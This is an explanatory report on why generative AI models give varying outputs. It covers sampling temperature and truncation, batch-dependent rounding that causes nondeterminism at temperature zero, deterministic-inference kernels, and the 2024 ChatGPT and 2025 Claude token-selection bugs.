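# Randomness and unexpected outputs in generative AI models, and the guidance for limiting them

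## How a generative model turns probabilities into output

Generative AI models are programs trained on large collections of examples to produce text, images, code or sound. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one kind, the large language model. A generative model usually gives a different output when a user repeats a request word for word. This is called nondeterminism, and most of it is deliberate, because the software that runs the model is designed to pick each piece of the output partly at random.

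Much of the resulting variety is harmless, since a second draft of a thank-you letter may be as good as the first. This report calls an output a deviation if it departs from the facts, the request or what the operator of the service allows. Operators want fewer deviations, and the obvious thing to try is reducing the randomness. This sometimes helps and sometimes makes matters worse because of how a model turns numbers into words.

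### From scores to probabilities

A language model works in tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries. A formula called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 200-token answer takes 200 rounds.

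Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities at three temperatures, rounded, are:

| Temperature | A (score 2) | B (score 1) | C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it. For example, if token A is 2.7 times as likely as token B at temperature 1, it is 7.4 times as likely at 0.5 and 1.6 times as likely at 2. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so if the model scores a wrong token above the right one, the wrong token stays more likely at any temperature.

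*Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) traces temperature to a 1985 paper by David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski on an early type of neural network, and gives the usual range as 0 to 2. According to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026), the defaults set by model vendors and by the programs that run models cluster between 0.6 and 1.0.

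At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest probability instead. This is called greedy decoding, and it removes the random draw. Servers still produce some variation at temperature zero, for reasons unrelated to the draw. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text as a whole because it chooses one token at a time. Suppose one opening word has probability 0.6 and its most probable continuation has probability 0.3, while another opening word has probability 0.4 and its most probable continuation has 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first word and produces a phrase with probability 0.18, although the other phrase has probability 0.36.

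When the model draws a token at random, it uses a random-number generator. The generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting number, the seed, so the numbers are not truly random. Each number falls between 0 and 1, and each token covers a share of that range equal to its probability. At temperature 1, A covers the range up to 0.67, B covers 0.67 to 0.91, and C covers the rest, so a draw of 0.70 picks B. At temperature 0.5, the same draw picks A. With the same seed, settings and probabilities, the whole text comes out the same. This helps in reproducing a fault, but it doesn't improve the output, because a seed that leads to a wrong answer will do so on every run.

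### Cutting off the tail

Developers rarely sample from the full distribution. Most tokens in a large vocabulary make no sense at any given point, and each of these has a small probability. Truncation sampling discards the improbable tokens before the draw and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. There are three common rules for deciding which tokens to discard.

Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, the example at temperature 1 loses C, and the probabilities of A and B rise to 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. With p = 0.85, it keeps A and B and removes C, because A alone has a probability of 0.67 and A and B together have 0.91. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least some fraction of the largest one. With a fraction of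 0.2, the minimum is 0.13, so it also keeps A and B and removes C.

So far the rules agree, but they give different results when the temperature changes. Top-k with k = 2 keeps A and B at any temperature. Top-p and min-p, with the values above, keep only A at temperature 0.5 and all three tokens at temperature 2. The order of operations therefore matters for top-p and min-p. If the software truncates before it applies the temperature, it removes C, and at temperature 2 it picks A with probability 0.62 and B with probability 0.38. La Rosa points out that llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary hardware, works in this order by default. In his tests on seven models, the order changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, so it matters little at everyday settings.

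*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed top-p because a fixed k suits some contexts and not others. "The capital of France is" has one sensible continuation, while "She opened the" has hundreds. A small k makes the second sentence dull, but a large k lets unsuitable words into the first, and rescaling then raises the probability of each of those words.

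Deployed systems usually cut off only a small share of the probability. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 or 0.999 as the typical top-p threshold for Claude, its language model. According to its *Release Notes*, Anthropic changed the default from 0.999 to 0.99 in 2025 "to increase answer quality and decrease tool errors".

### Why developers sample at all

A model can generate text without random selection, because its best guess is available at every step. Developers long avoided random selection in translation and summarisation, where the input largely determines the output. They used beam search, which carries several candidate texts forward and returns the most probable. Beam search fails on open-ended writing. OpenAI used top-k sampling, a random method, to produce the much-admired article about unicorns that it published with its GPT-2 model in February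 2019. Holtzman and colleagues set out to explain why random selection was necessary.

In one experiment, GPT-2 Large continued opening paragraphs from web pages, producing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens each. A passage counted as looping if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. Greedy decoding produced loops in 73.66% of passages and beam search with 16 candidates in 28.94%, compared with 0.28% for human-written text. Loops tend to continue because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability that the model gives to the next one.

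Language models assign fairly low probability to human writing. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. Human text scored 12.38, while greedy text, which always uses the most probable next token, scored 1.50. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, and that text made up entirely of predictable words therefore reads as unnatural, however good the model.

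Sampling from the full distribution erred in the other direction. Its text had a perplexity of 22.73 and drifted into nonsense; one passage about stranded whales contained the invented word "umidauda", apparently a bird. The nonsense came from the tail of the distribution, which holds tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together come up often. Top-p at 0.95 brought perplexity to 13.13 and repetition to 0.36%, both close to the figures for human text. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical account in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has some chance of occurring in the true distribution of language, which the model imitates imperfectly. This guarantee covers only whether the wording is plausible. Human text can contain false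 dates as well as correct ones, so truncation will often let both through.

GPT-2 is a small, old model, and looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved. Looping returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open models problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest, and counted a response as looping if any 30-unit stretch of text appeared at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperature. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of responses, and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%.

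In one of their explanations, the training examples reach a point in a proof where they take the correct next step with probability 1 − p and restate something already known with probability p. The correct step differs from problem to problem, and the model cannot distinguish the right one from the other candidates, of which there are n in total. Training therefore leads it to split the 1 − p evenly, so each candidate gets (1 − p)/n while restating keeps its full p. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each candidate step has probability 0.14 and restating has 0.3. Greedy decoding picks the most probable option, so it always restates, even though the examples made progress 70% of the time. Restating leaves the model at much the same point in the proof, so it restates again.

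A higher temperature gets the model out of the loop by making it choose less probable steps more often. It does not teach the model which step is correct, and at high temperature the small models still wrote much longer answers than the larger model whose outputs they had learned from. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap for this reason, which seems fair because the randomness compensates for a defect in what the model has learned.

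Vendors' advice has changed accordingly. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly in mathematics and reasoning. Some vendors have since withdrawn the controls. From Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, Google ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k that a developer sends, and it plans to reject such requests in future models. It suggests that developers who want more consistent output use explicit written instructions instead. Claude Opus 5 already returns an error for non-default values, as Opus 4.7 did, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. People who run a model on their own machines can still change these inference parameters, the settings that apply when a trained model runs, but customers of the newest commercial models may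 be unable to follow advice to "lower the temperature".

### How small chances add up

Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of drawing a token that spoils the answer. The chance of drawing no such token in 200 steps is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so about 87% of 200-token answers would contain at least one.

This is why lowering top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 has a larger effect than it seems. The tokens removed by the stricter setting can hold about 0.9% of the probability at each step, and at that rate at least one of them would appear in 84% of 200-token answers. Most would only be odd word choices, but in a line of code or a command to another program, a single odd token can make it fail.

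Actual output does not follow this arithmetic closely, because the steps are not independent. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one poor choice changes the odds of another. Holtzman and colleagues describe how, when a model samples from its full distribution, unlikely tokens accumulate into a context unlike anything in human writing, which makes later predictions worse. The risk is also concentrated at a few points where the text could continue in several ways, since many tokens in a sentence are nearly certain.

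The true figure is also lower because a model can correct mistakes in its own text, and reasoning models learn from examples that backtrack. Anthropic says its tests missed a fault in its servers partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Some models recover better than others. In one case, Pipis and colleagues took a small model's working from just before its final loop and had a larger model continue it, still under greedy decoding. The larger model did not get stuck and made good progress.

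La Rosa tested thirteen open models on two sets of questions at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.3. On the set that needs longer working (a median of 398 tokens), six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy between the lowest temperature and the highest. On the other set (a median of 212 tokens), only two had large losses. The lost accuracy on the first set came from text that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, not from an increase in wrong answers. This is consistent with models failing to recover from errors, which then accumulate over a long text until it becomes incoherent, although the two sets also differ in subject and format.

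The same sum works better across runs than within one. If a request has probability p of producing a deviation, the chance of at least one deviation in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1% and k is 100, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. This assumes the runs are independent, which is reasonable because separate runs with fresh seeds do not depend on each other's output. However, p is the failure rate for one particular request, which may differ from the rate across a service. A 1% failure rate across a service could mean that every request fails 1% of the time, or that one request in a hundred always fails and the others never do. In the second case, running a request 100 times reveals nothing that the first run did not.

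### Images

Most image generators use a process called diffusion, in which the randomness comes mainly at the start. The program fills a grid with random numbers, which would look like television static if displayed. The model then removes a little of this noise at each of several dozen steps, guided by the user's text, until a picture remains. The seed determines the starting noise, as well as the fresh noise that some versions of the process add along the way. The same seed with the same prompt, model and settings gives the same picture or one very close to it, and a new seed gives a new composition. A few generators build pictures out of tokens instead, and what was said above about sampling applies directly to them.

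The guidance scale is the nearest thing to temperature in a diffusion model. At each step the model makes two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt (e_prompt) and one without it (e_blank), and the program combines them as e_blank + w × (e_prompt − e_blank), where w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the result is the estimate with the prompt. Larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect, so the pictures match the description more closely and resemble each other more, and at very high values the colours and contrast become garish. Low values give more variety, but more of the pictures leave out part of the request. Unlike temperature zero, a high guidance scale does not make the output deterministic, because the starting noise still differs from seed to seed.

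### Four reasons why an output may surprise

Sampling is meant to produce harmless variation. Peeperkorn and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Write a story." a hundred times at each of several temperatures. In a task like this, a second story that differs from the first is not an error. An operator who needs identical wording, such as for a legal notice, should store the text instead of generating it each time.

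Chance errors occur when the model gives the right token the highest probability but a different token is sampled. If A is the correct answer in the example above, sampling gets it wrong 33% of the time at temperature 1 and 13% at temperature 0.5, while greedy decoding never does. Lowering the temperature reduces these errors, and so does truncation.

Now suppose the correct answer is B. The model is right 24% of the time at temperature 1 and 12% at 0.5. Under greedy decoding it gives the same wrong answer on every run. The error is in what the model has learned, so reducing randomness only makes the right answer less frequent. Pipis and colleagues watched a small model working on a problem about divisibility by 22 make a mistake, reach a contradiction, start over, and make the same mistake again, several times. Hallucinations are plausible outputs that are false or refer to something that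 does not exist, such as a software package nobody has published. They can arise either by chance or from what the model has learned. Correcting the learned kind takes better training, a reliable source for the model to consult, or a check on the output.

Faults in the serving software can separately cause unexpected output, even when the model itself is sound. In August 2025 a misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the text, and a few users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Changing the prompt or temperature doesn't fix such a fault; engineers have to find the bug. The company rolled the change back on September 2, eight days after deploying it. Two other faults were degrading Claude's answers over the same period, and the mix of complaints didn't point to a single cause.

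An operator who controls the settings can distinguish most of these causes by repeating one request, perhaps twenty times with fresh seeds, and then once with greedy decoding. If only some of the sampled answers are wrong and the greedy answer is right, chance is the likely cause. If the greedy answer is also wrong, the fault probably lies in what the model has learned, even if many of the sampled answers were right. A serving fault tends to correlate with something that should make no difference, such as the hour or the machine that handled the request.

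## The same request sent a thousand times at temperature zero

On most servers, the greedy run in that check doesn't always give the same answer, even though it involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, measures this variation and traces its cause. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

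All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. After the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The 992 must have split many more times later to produce so many versions.

### How rounding changes a sentence

Computers keep a limited number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 the same way and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Many models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps fewer than three decimal digits, and every token's score depends on a very large number of such additions.

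The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Graphics chips are efficient only when they process a lot of data at once, so a server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up the work in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. In a large batch, each core of the chip can do whole sums by itself. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so a kernel may split a sum of 100 terms into five sums of 20, give them to five cores and add the five results at the end, which changes the order of addition. The rounding behind a customer's answer therefore varies with how many other people are using the service, which the customer can't control.

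These shifts matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such case. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead. The gap in the first run corresponds to a difference of 0.125 between the raw scores. That is the smallest step bfloat16 can represent for numbers between 16 and 32, so the two words may have been a single rounding step apart.

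Near-ties are a small share of all steps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same texts through a small Qwen model twice individually and once in a batch of 32. The two individual runs agreed at all 32,640 steps. Batching changed the top token at 62 steps (0.19%). At each of these, the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart, so the top token was at most about 5% more likely than the runner-up. But one changed token is enough to change an answer. When they had a small model solve school mathematics problems, 53.8% of its answers in a batch of 32 differed at some point from its answers in a batch of one.

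Once two texts differ, they seldom match again. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under ordinary traffic, with 512 tokens of output each. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch they differed again almost immediately. The study appears to compare the texts position by position, so one extra word can make otherwise identical sentences count as different, and the results may overstate how much the meaning changed.

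### Timing as the rival explanation

An older explanation is that the variation comes from the timing of parallel work. A chip runs thousands of threads at once, and if each adds its result to a shared total as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which threads finish first. That order could change from run to run even with an identical batch. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes their passage before rejecting it.

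The laboratory agrees that some kernels behave like this. They rely on an operation called an atomic add, which accepts numbers in any order, but the laboratory says a typical pass through a language model generating text contains none. Kernels can avoid atomic adds with almost no loss of performance. With a large batch, no sum needs splitting, and when a kernel does split one, it can combine the parts in a fixed order. The laboratory multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same bits each time. It then multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and got different results for that row.

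Other evidence supports the laboratory's explanation. If thread timing mattered, the solo runs by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty would have shown some flips, but they showed none. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also describes atomic adds as uncommon when models generate text. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues remain valid because they compared different batch sizes, chip types and numbers of chips, all of which can change the order of addition without any race between threads.

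Many servers also store their work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) points out that this changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass, which can change the rounding, as a change in batch size can. Other requests can affect mixture-of-experts models more directly. These models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and *DiFR* (2025) explains that if those parts have limited capacity, where a token goes can depend on the other requests in the batch.

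### Fixing the order and paying for it

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to make every kernel add in the same order whatever the batch size, a property it calls batch invariance. Attention, the step in which the model weighs the earlier tokens, was the hardest part. A kernel usually divides these tokens into as many equal parts as it needs to keep the chip busy, for example four parts of 250 for a text of 1,000 tokens. The new kernel keeps the size of the parts constant instead, so it always divides the same text into three parts of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Since changing the kernels removed the variation, limits on expert capacity can't have caused it, even though the Qwen model is a mixture of experts.

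The fixed order is slower because it gives up the fastest way of dividing the work. The laboratory timed 1,000 short answers from a smaller Qwen model on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. They took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35% on SGLang, another serving program. LMSYS had switched off the reuse of stored prompts for these tests, so the figure may not hold for operators who rely on that reuse.

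Gond and colleagues measured a loss of 24% to 36% of SGLang's throughput, and found that a single request for a deterministic answer can slow down all the others in its batch. A server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 had to be deterministic, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell to 415. In their alternative, the server generates at full speed, then recomputes that one request's tokens in groups of a fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. If a token doesn't match, the server goes back and resumes generating from that point. This kept the mixed batch at 911 tokens per second.

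Calculating with more digits also makes output changes rarer. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared number formats, batching changed 320 tokens in bfloat16, 45 in a more precise 16-bit format and none in 32-bit arithmetic, which needs roughly twice the memory and computation. Extra precision doesn't always eliminate the changes, since Yuan and colleagues still saw slight variation in 32-bit arithmetic on some tests.

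As of 2026, the serving programs vLLM and SGLang both have a deterministic mode that is off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta. The feature at first required Nvidia's H100 generation or newer, but it now also supports older Nvidia chips and chips from AMD and Intel. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists a similar range of hardware, though some kernels lack some features.

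Operators should check that the mode works on their own machines. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) found that every small model it tested still varied under vLLM's first version of the mode. Operators should test prompts of several lengths, because some shapes are stable by accident. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no effect from batching at 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens a batch of 8 or 16 shifted the scores at more than half the steps.

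### What a seed can guarantee

Setting a seed does not remove this variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random draws but not the arithmetic. In the three-token example, rounding can move the boundary between A and B, so a draw that falls almost exactly on it could pick either token. In some software, batching also changes the draws themselves. LMSYS therefore had to replace the standard sampling function, and SGLang now computes each draw from the request's own seed. With this change and batch-invariant kernels, the same seed gives the same text even at a high temperature.

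Customers of a hosted service can't guarantee identical answers themselves. Setting a seed, if the provider accepts one, makes repeated answers more alike, but the provider still controls the batching, software and chips. Even batch-invariant kernels give identical results only while the model, software and type of chip stay the same, according to *DiFR*. A customer who needs an exact repeat therefore has to save the original output or rely on the provider to keep all of these fixed.

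### How far accuracy moves

Repeated runs can differ in accuracy as well as wording. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each on five models, including GPT-4o, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. On some sets, accuracy differed by as much as 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. When the group ran one of the models on its own machines without the usual speed optimisations, the output didn't vary.

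Yuan and colleagues tested 12 set-ups that differed in batch size, type of chip and number of chips. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in bfloat16, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the set-ups. That figure is large partly because the examination has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Reasoning models still tend to vary more than others, since the top candidates may be nearly tied at any of the thousands of tokens in their working. On the same examination, a non-reasoning model of similar size had a standard deviation of 1.71 points.

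More recent measurements on large sets of questions show that total scores change little between runs. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of GPT-4o-mini on 1,540 questions, with scores between 77.86% and 78.70%. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports reruns of four models on 6,596 versions of school mathematics problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed, about equally from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so average accuracy hardly changed.

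An average can hide changes in individual results. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded the same homework from 23 students five times at temperature zero. Fifteen students got the same score every time, and the other eight students' scores varied by up to one point. GPT-5, which did not accept a temperature below 1, gave only three students a constant score, and one student's scores varied by five points. The two models differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole gap, but setting it to zero probably removes much of the variation, even when it can't remove all of it.

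Switching serving software can have a larger effect than batching. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a comparison of five serving programs in which one model's accuracy on school mathematics differed by up to 16.6 points with the same prompts and sampling settings. Some of the difference came from the programs' default settings, which an operator can correct, and some came from rounding.

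### What repeatable output is good for

Deterministic output is most useful for testing and debugging, and LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for these. If a developer changes one line of code and the text changes, the developer knows that line caused it. Engineers can also replay a failing request until they find the cause. This is hard when a fault appears and disappears as traffic changes, as a compiler bug behind some of Claude's errors did in 2025.

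Identical arithmetic also helps with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. If the program that generates the answers rounds differently from the one that trains the model, the training uses slightly wrong probabilities. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, one such run collapsed partway through. A run with identical arithmetic in both programs trained smoothly, but so did one that used a standard statistical correction instead.

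Making outputs repeatable does not make them more likely to be right. Batch-invariant kernels still round, but they do so the same way each time, so rounding can still decide between tokens with nearly equal scores. Repeatability also applies only when the prompt is identical. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats and in 57% of runs with altered prompts. A deterministic server would remove only the variation between exact repeats.

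Wrong answers also become repeatable. On the 100 college mathematics questions used by Atil and colleagues, GPT-3.5 chose the same option in all ten runs on 89 questions and got 61 questions wrong every time. GPT-4o was consistent on only 50 questions, but its median accuracy was 69%, compared with 38% for GPT-3.5, so an operator choosing by consistency would have picked the less accurate model.

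## Two chatbot failures in the step that selects tokens

Rounding affects the choice only between tokens with almost equal scores, so either choice usually makes sense. A bug in the code that selects tokens can do much more damage, because it can insert a token that doesn't fit the text or discard the best one. OpenAI had such a failure in February 2024, and Anthropic had two in August 2025. All three began with changes meant to improve the service.

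### ChatGPT, February 2024

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT users began posting screenshots of answers that made no sense. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) describes several. One answer recommended a jazz album and then repeated "Happy listening" more than a dozen times. Others drifted into Spanish or Latin, and an apology for earlier mistakes began "Would it glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth".

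The problem seemed to affect only GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why*. Some users said their conversations started normally and then became incoherent. A fault in token selection would cause this, because its errors accumulate.

That evening, OpenAI announced that it was investigating, and seven minutes later it said it had identified the problem. ChatGPT was working normally again on Wednesday, February 21. OpenAI explained the failure in a few sentences in *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024). An optimisation had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses tokens, which the software stores as numbers. The model "chose slightly wrong numbers" because kernels gave incorrect results on some configurations of graphics chips.

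If OpenAI meant the numbers that identify tokens, a small error could ruin a sentence. Tokens with neighbouring numbers can have unrelated meanings, so if 5,001 stands for "river", 5,002 might stand for "tax". But kernels also compute the scores, so the statement could mean that the scores were wrong. OpenAI did not name the kernel or the chips, say how many people got bad answers, or explain why its tests had missed the bug. Some users blamed the temperature setting, but Popular Science could not confirm this. A commenter on Language Log's *ChatGPT having a stroke?* (2024) took the statement to mean that the calculations had too little precision, but OpenAI didn't say so.

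### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic published a much fuller account of its failures, which came from three overlapping faults. One of these, a routing error, did not involve token selection. From August 5, it sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers then made the error more common, and at its peak, during one hour on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

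The fault that put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers began on August 25 on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to speed up generation gave unsuitable tokens too high a probability and also caused obvious syntax errors in some code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The other token-selection fault had a longer history. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when it should return only that token. Claude computed the probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, but the TPU's processor works natively in 32 bits. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, could therefore run some steps in 32 bits to save time. As a result, steps that should have identified the same token as the most probable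 identified different ones.

In a simplified example using the earlier three-token vocabulary, A has a probability of 0.66524 at temperature 1, which bfloat16 rounds to 0.66406. Suppose one step finds the highest probability in 32 bits and another keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that high. A's rounded probability is too low, so the software discards A.

Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for temperature zero. On August 25 or 26, 2025 (Anthropic gives both dates), they deployed a rewrite of the sampling code to fix the mismatch itself. They removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary, but it had also been hiding a deeper bug.

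The deeper bug was in an operation called approximate top-k. The software needs the most probable tokens to apply top-p, but a full sort is slow because Claude is spread over many chips. Approximate top-k is faster because it allows errors among the least probable tokens, where they should do no harm. A compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results, which could leave out the most probable token.

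This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before or after, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and found matching complaints about Opus 3. The engineers could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. They then switched to exact top-k, which was no longer prohibitively slow, and standardised some other operations on 32-bit precision.

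### Why no temperature setting would have prevented the faults

Lowering the temperature reduces chance errors, but it can't restore a missing token. If the top-k bug removes A from the example, only B and C are left. The software then picks B 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and always at 0.

A lower temperature can worsen the effects of the fault that inflated improbable tokens. Suppose the fault raises C's score from 0 to 5. The software then picks C 94% of the time at temperature 1 and 99.7% at 0.5, compared with 9% and 2% when the scores are correct. A low temperature would suppress C only if C's inflated score were still below A's. Anthropic doesn't say how often that happened, so a low setting might have reduced stray characters for some users, but it wouldn't have fixed the fault. Stricter truncation has the same weakness because it also relies on the faulty probabilities.

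For ChatGPT, the effect of temperature depends on what OpenAI meant by "wrong numbers". If the software drew the right token and then output the wrong number for it, temperature did not affect the error. If the scores were wrong, a lower temperature would have favoured whichever token the kernel had wrongly scored highest.

### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the cause

OpenAI found its bug quickly, probably because whole answers turned into gibberish. Anthropic's routing error began on August 5, but the company didn't open an investigation until late August. The early complaints looked like the normal variation in feedback, since users complain about bad answers even when nothing is broken.

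The company's own tests were too noisy to settle the question. If a model scores about 80% on a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is about 1.3 percentage points. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can lower that score by at most 0.8 points. Claude could also recover from isolated mistakes, which reduced the effect further.

Privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't see the examples they needed to reproduce a bug. The three faults also had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to traffic routing.

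The company's public notices were also piecemeal. The first covered only Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. A later one, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic status*, added Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. By then, some Sonnet 4 users had been getting worse answers for almost a month.

Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters before each deployment. These would catch Thai in an English answer, but not a wrong English word. The company has also developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, which should help detect faults like the missing top token, where the output can still look plausible. It planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use, because a test elsewhere can't reveal that live requests are going to the wrong machines. Better tools for investigating users' reports would help find a fault sooner after deployment,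 but would not prevent one.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News. He noted an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically, and objected that Anthropic's plans relied on more evaluations instead. The criticism is reasonable, since top-k has a known right answer that a program can check without judging any text. However, a test of top-k alone could have missed this bug, because it appeared or disappeared depending on the operations around it. The check would have to run inside the complete program and at many batch sizes.

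### Separating faults from normal variation

Some variation at temperature zero is harmless, so an operator may mistake a bug for normal variation. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) classifies 102 bugs that produced unexpected tokens. Garbled characters were the main symptom in 37 of them. In another 17, the output varied between optimisation methods or computing environments even with all randomness turned off.

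Knowing the seed helps tell the two apart, because you can then work out which token the software should have drawn. In the three-token example at temperature 1, a draw of 0.30 should select A and is too far from the boundary with B for rounding to matter, so a server that returns B has a fault.

*DiFR* turns this idea into a test, although it draws tokens by a different method. A trusted copy of the model processes the server's output and computes which token the seed should have produced at each position, and the test measures how far the server's choice was from that token. Normally, more than 98% of tokens match. The researchers planted a bug that picked 1% of tokens at random from the model's top 2 or top 32 candidates, ignoring their scores.

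The test detected both versions of the bug in a small Llama model. In a larger Qwen model, the average score missed the top-2 version when the normal runs came from several types of chip, because those runs already differed from one another. Giving more weight to rare, large discrepancies made it detectable. The test requires a copy of the model, so customers can use it to check a company that hosts an open model, but they depend on the vendor for a closed model like Claude.

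A known fault can still be hard to locate. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved bugs in vLLM and SGLang that lowered output quality without triggering an error message. One bug, a mistake in how the software applied attention, reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a common-sense test by nearly 30%. The developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations.

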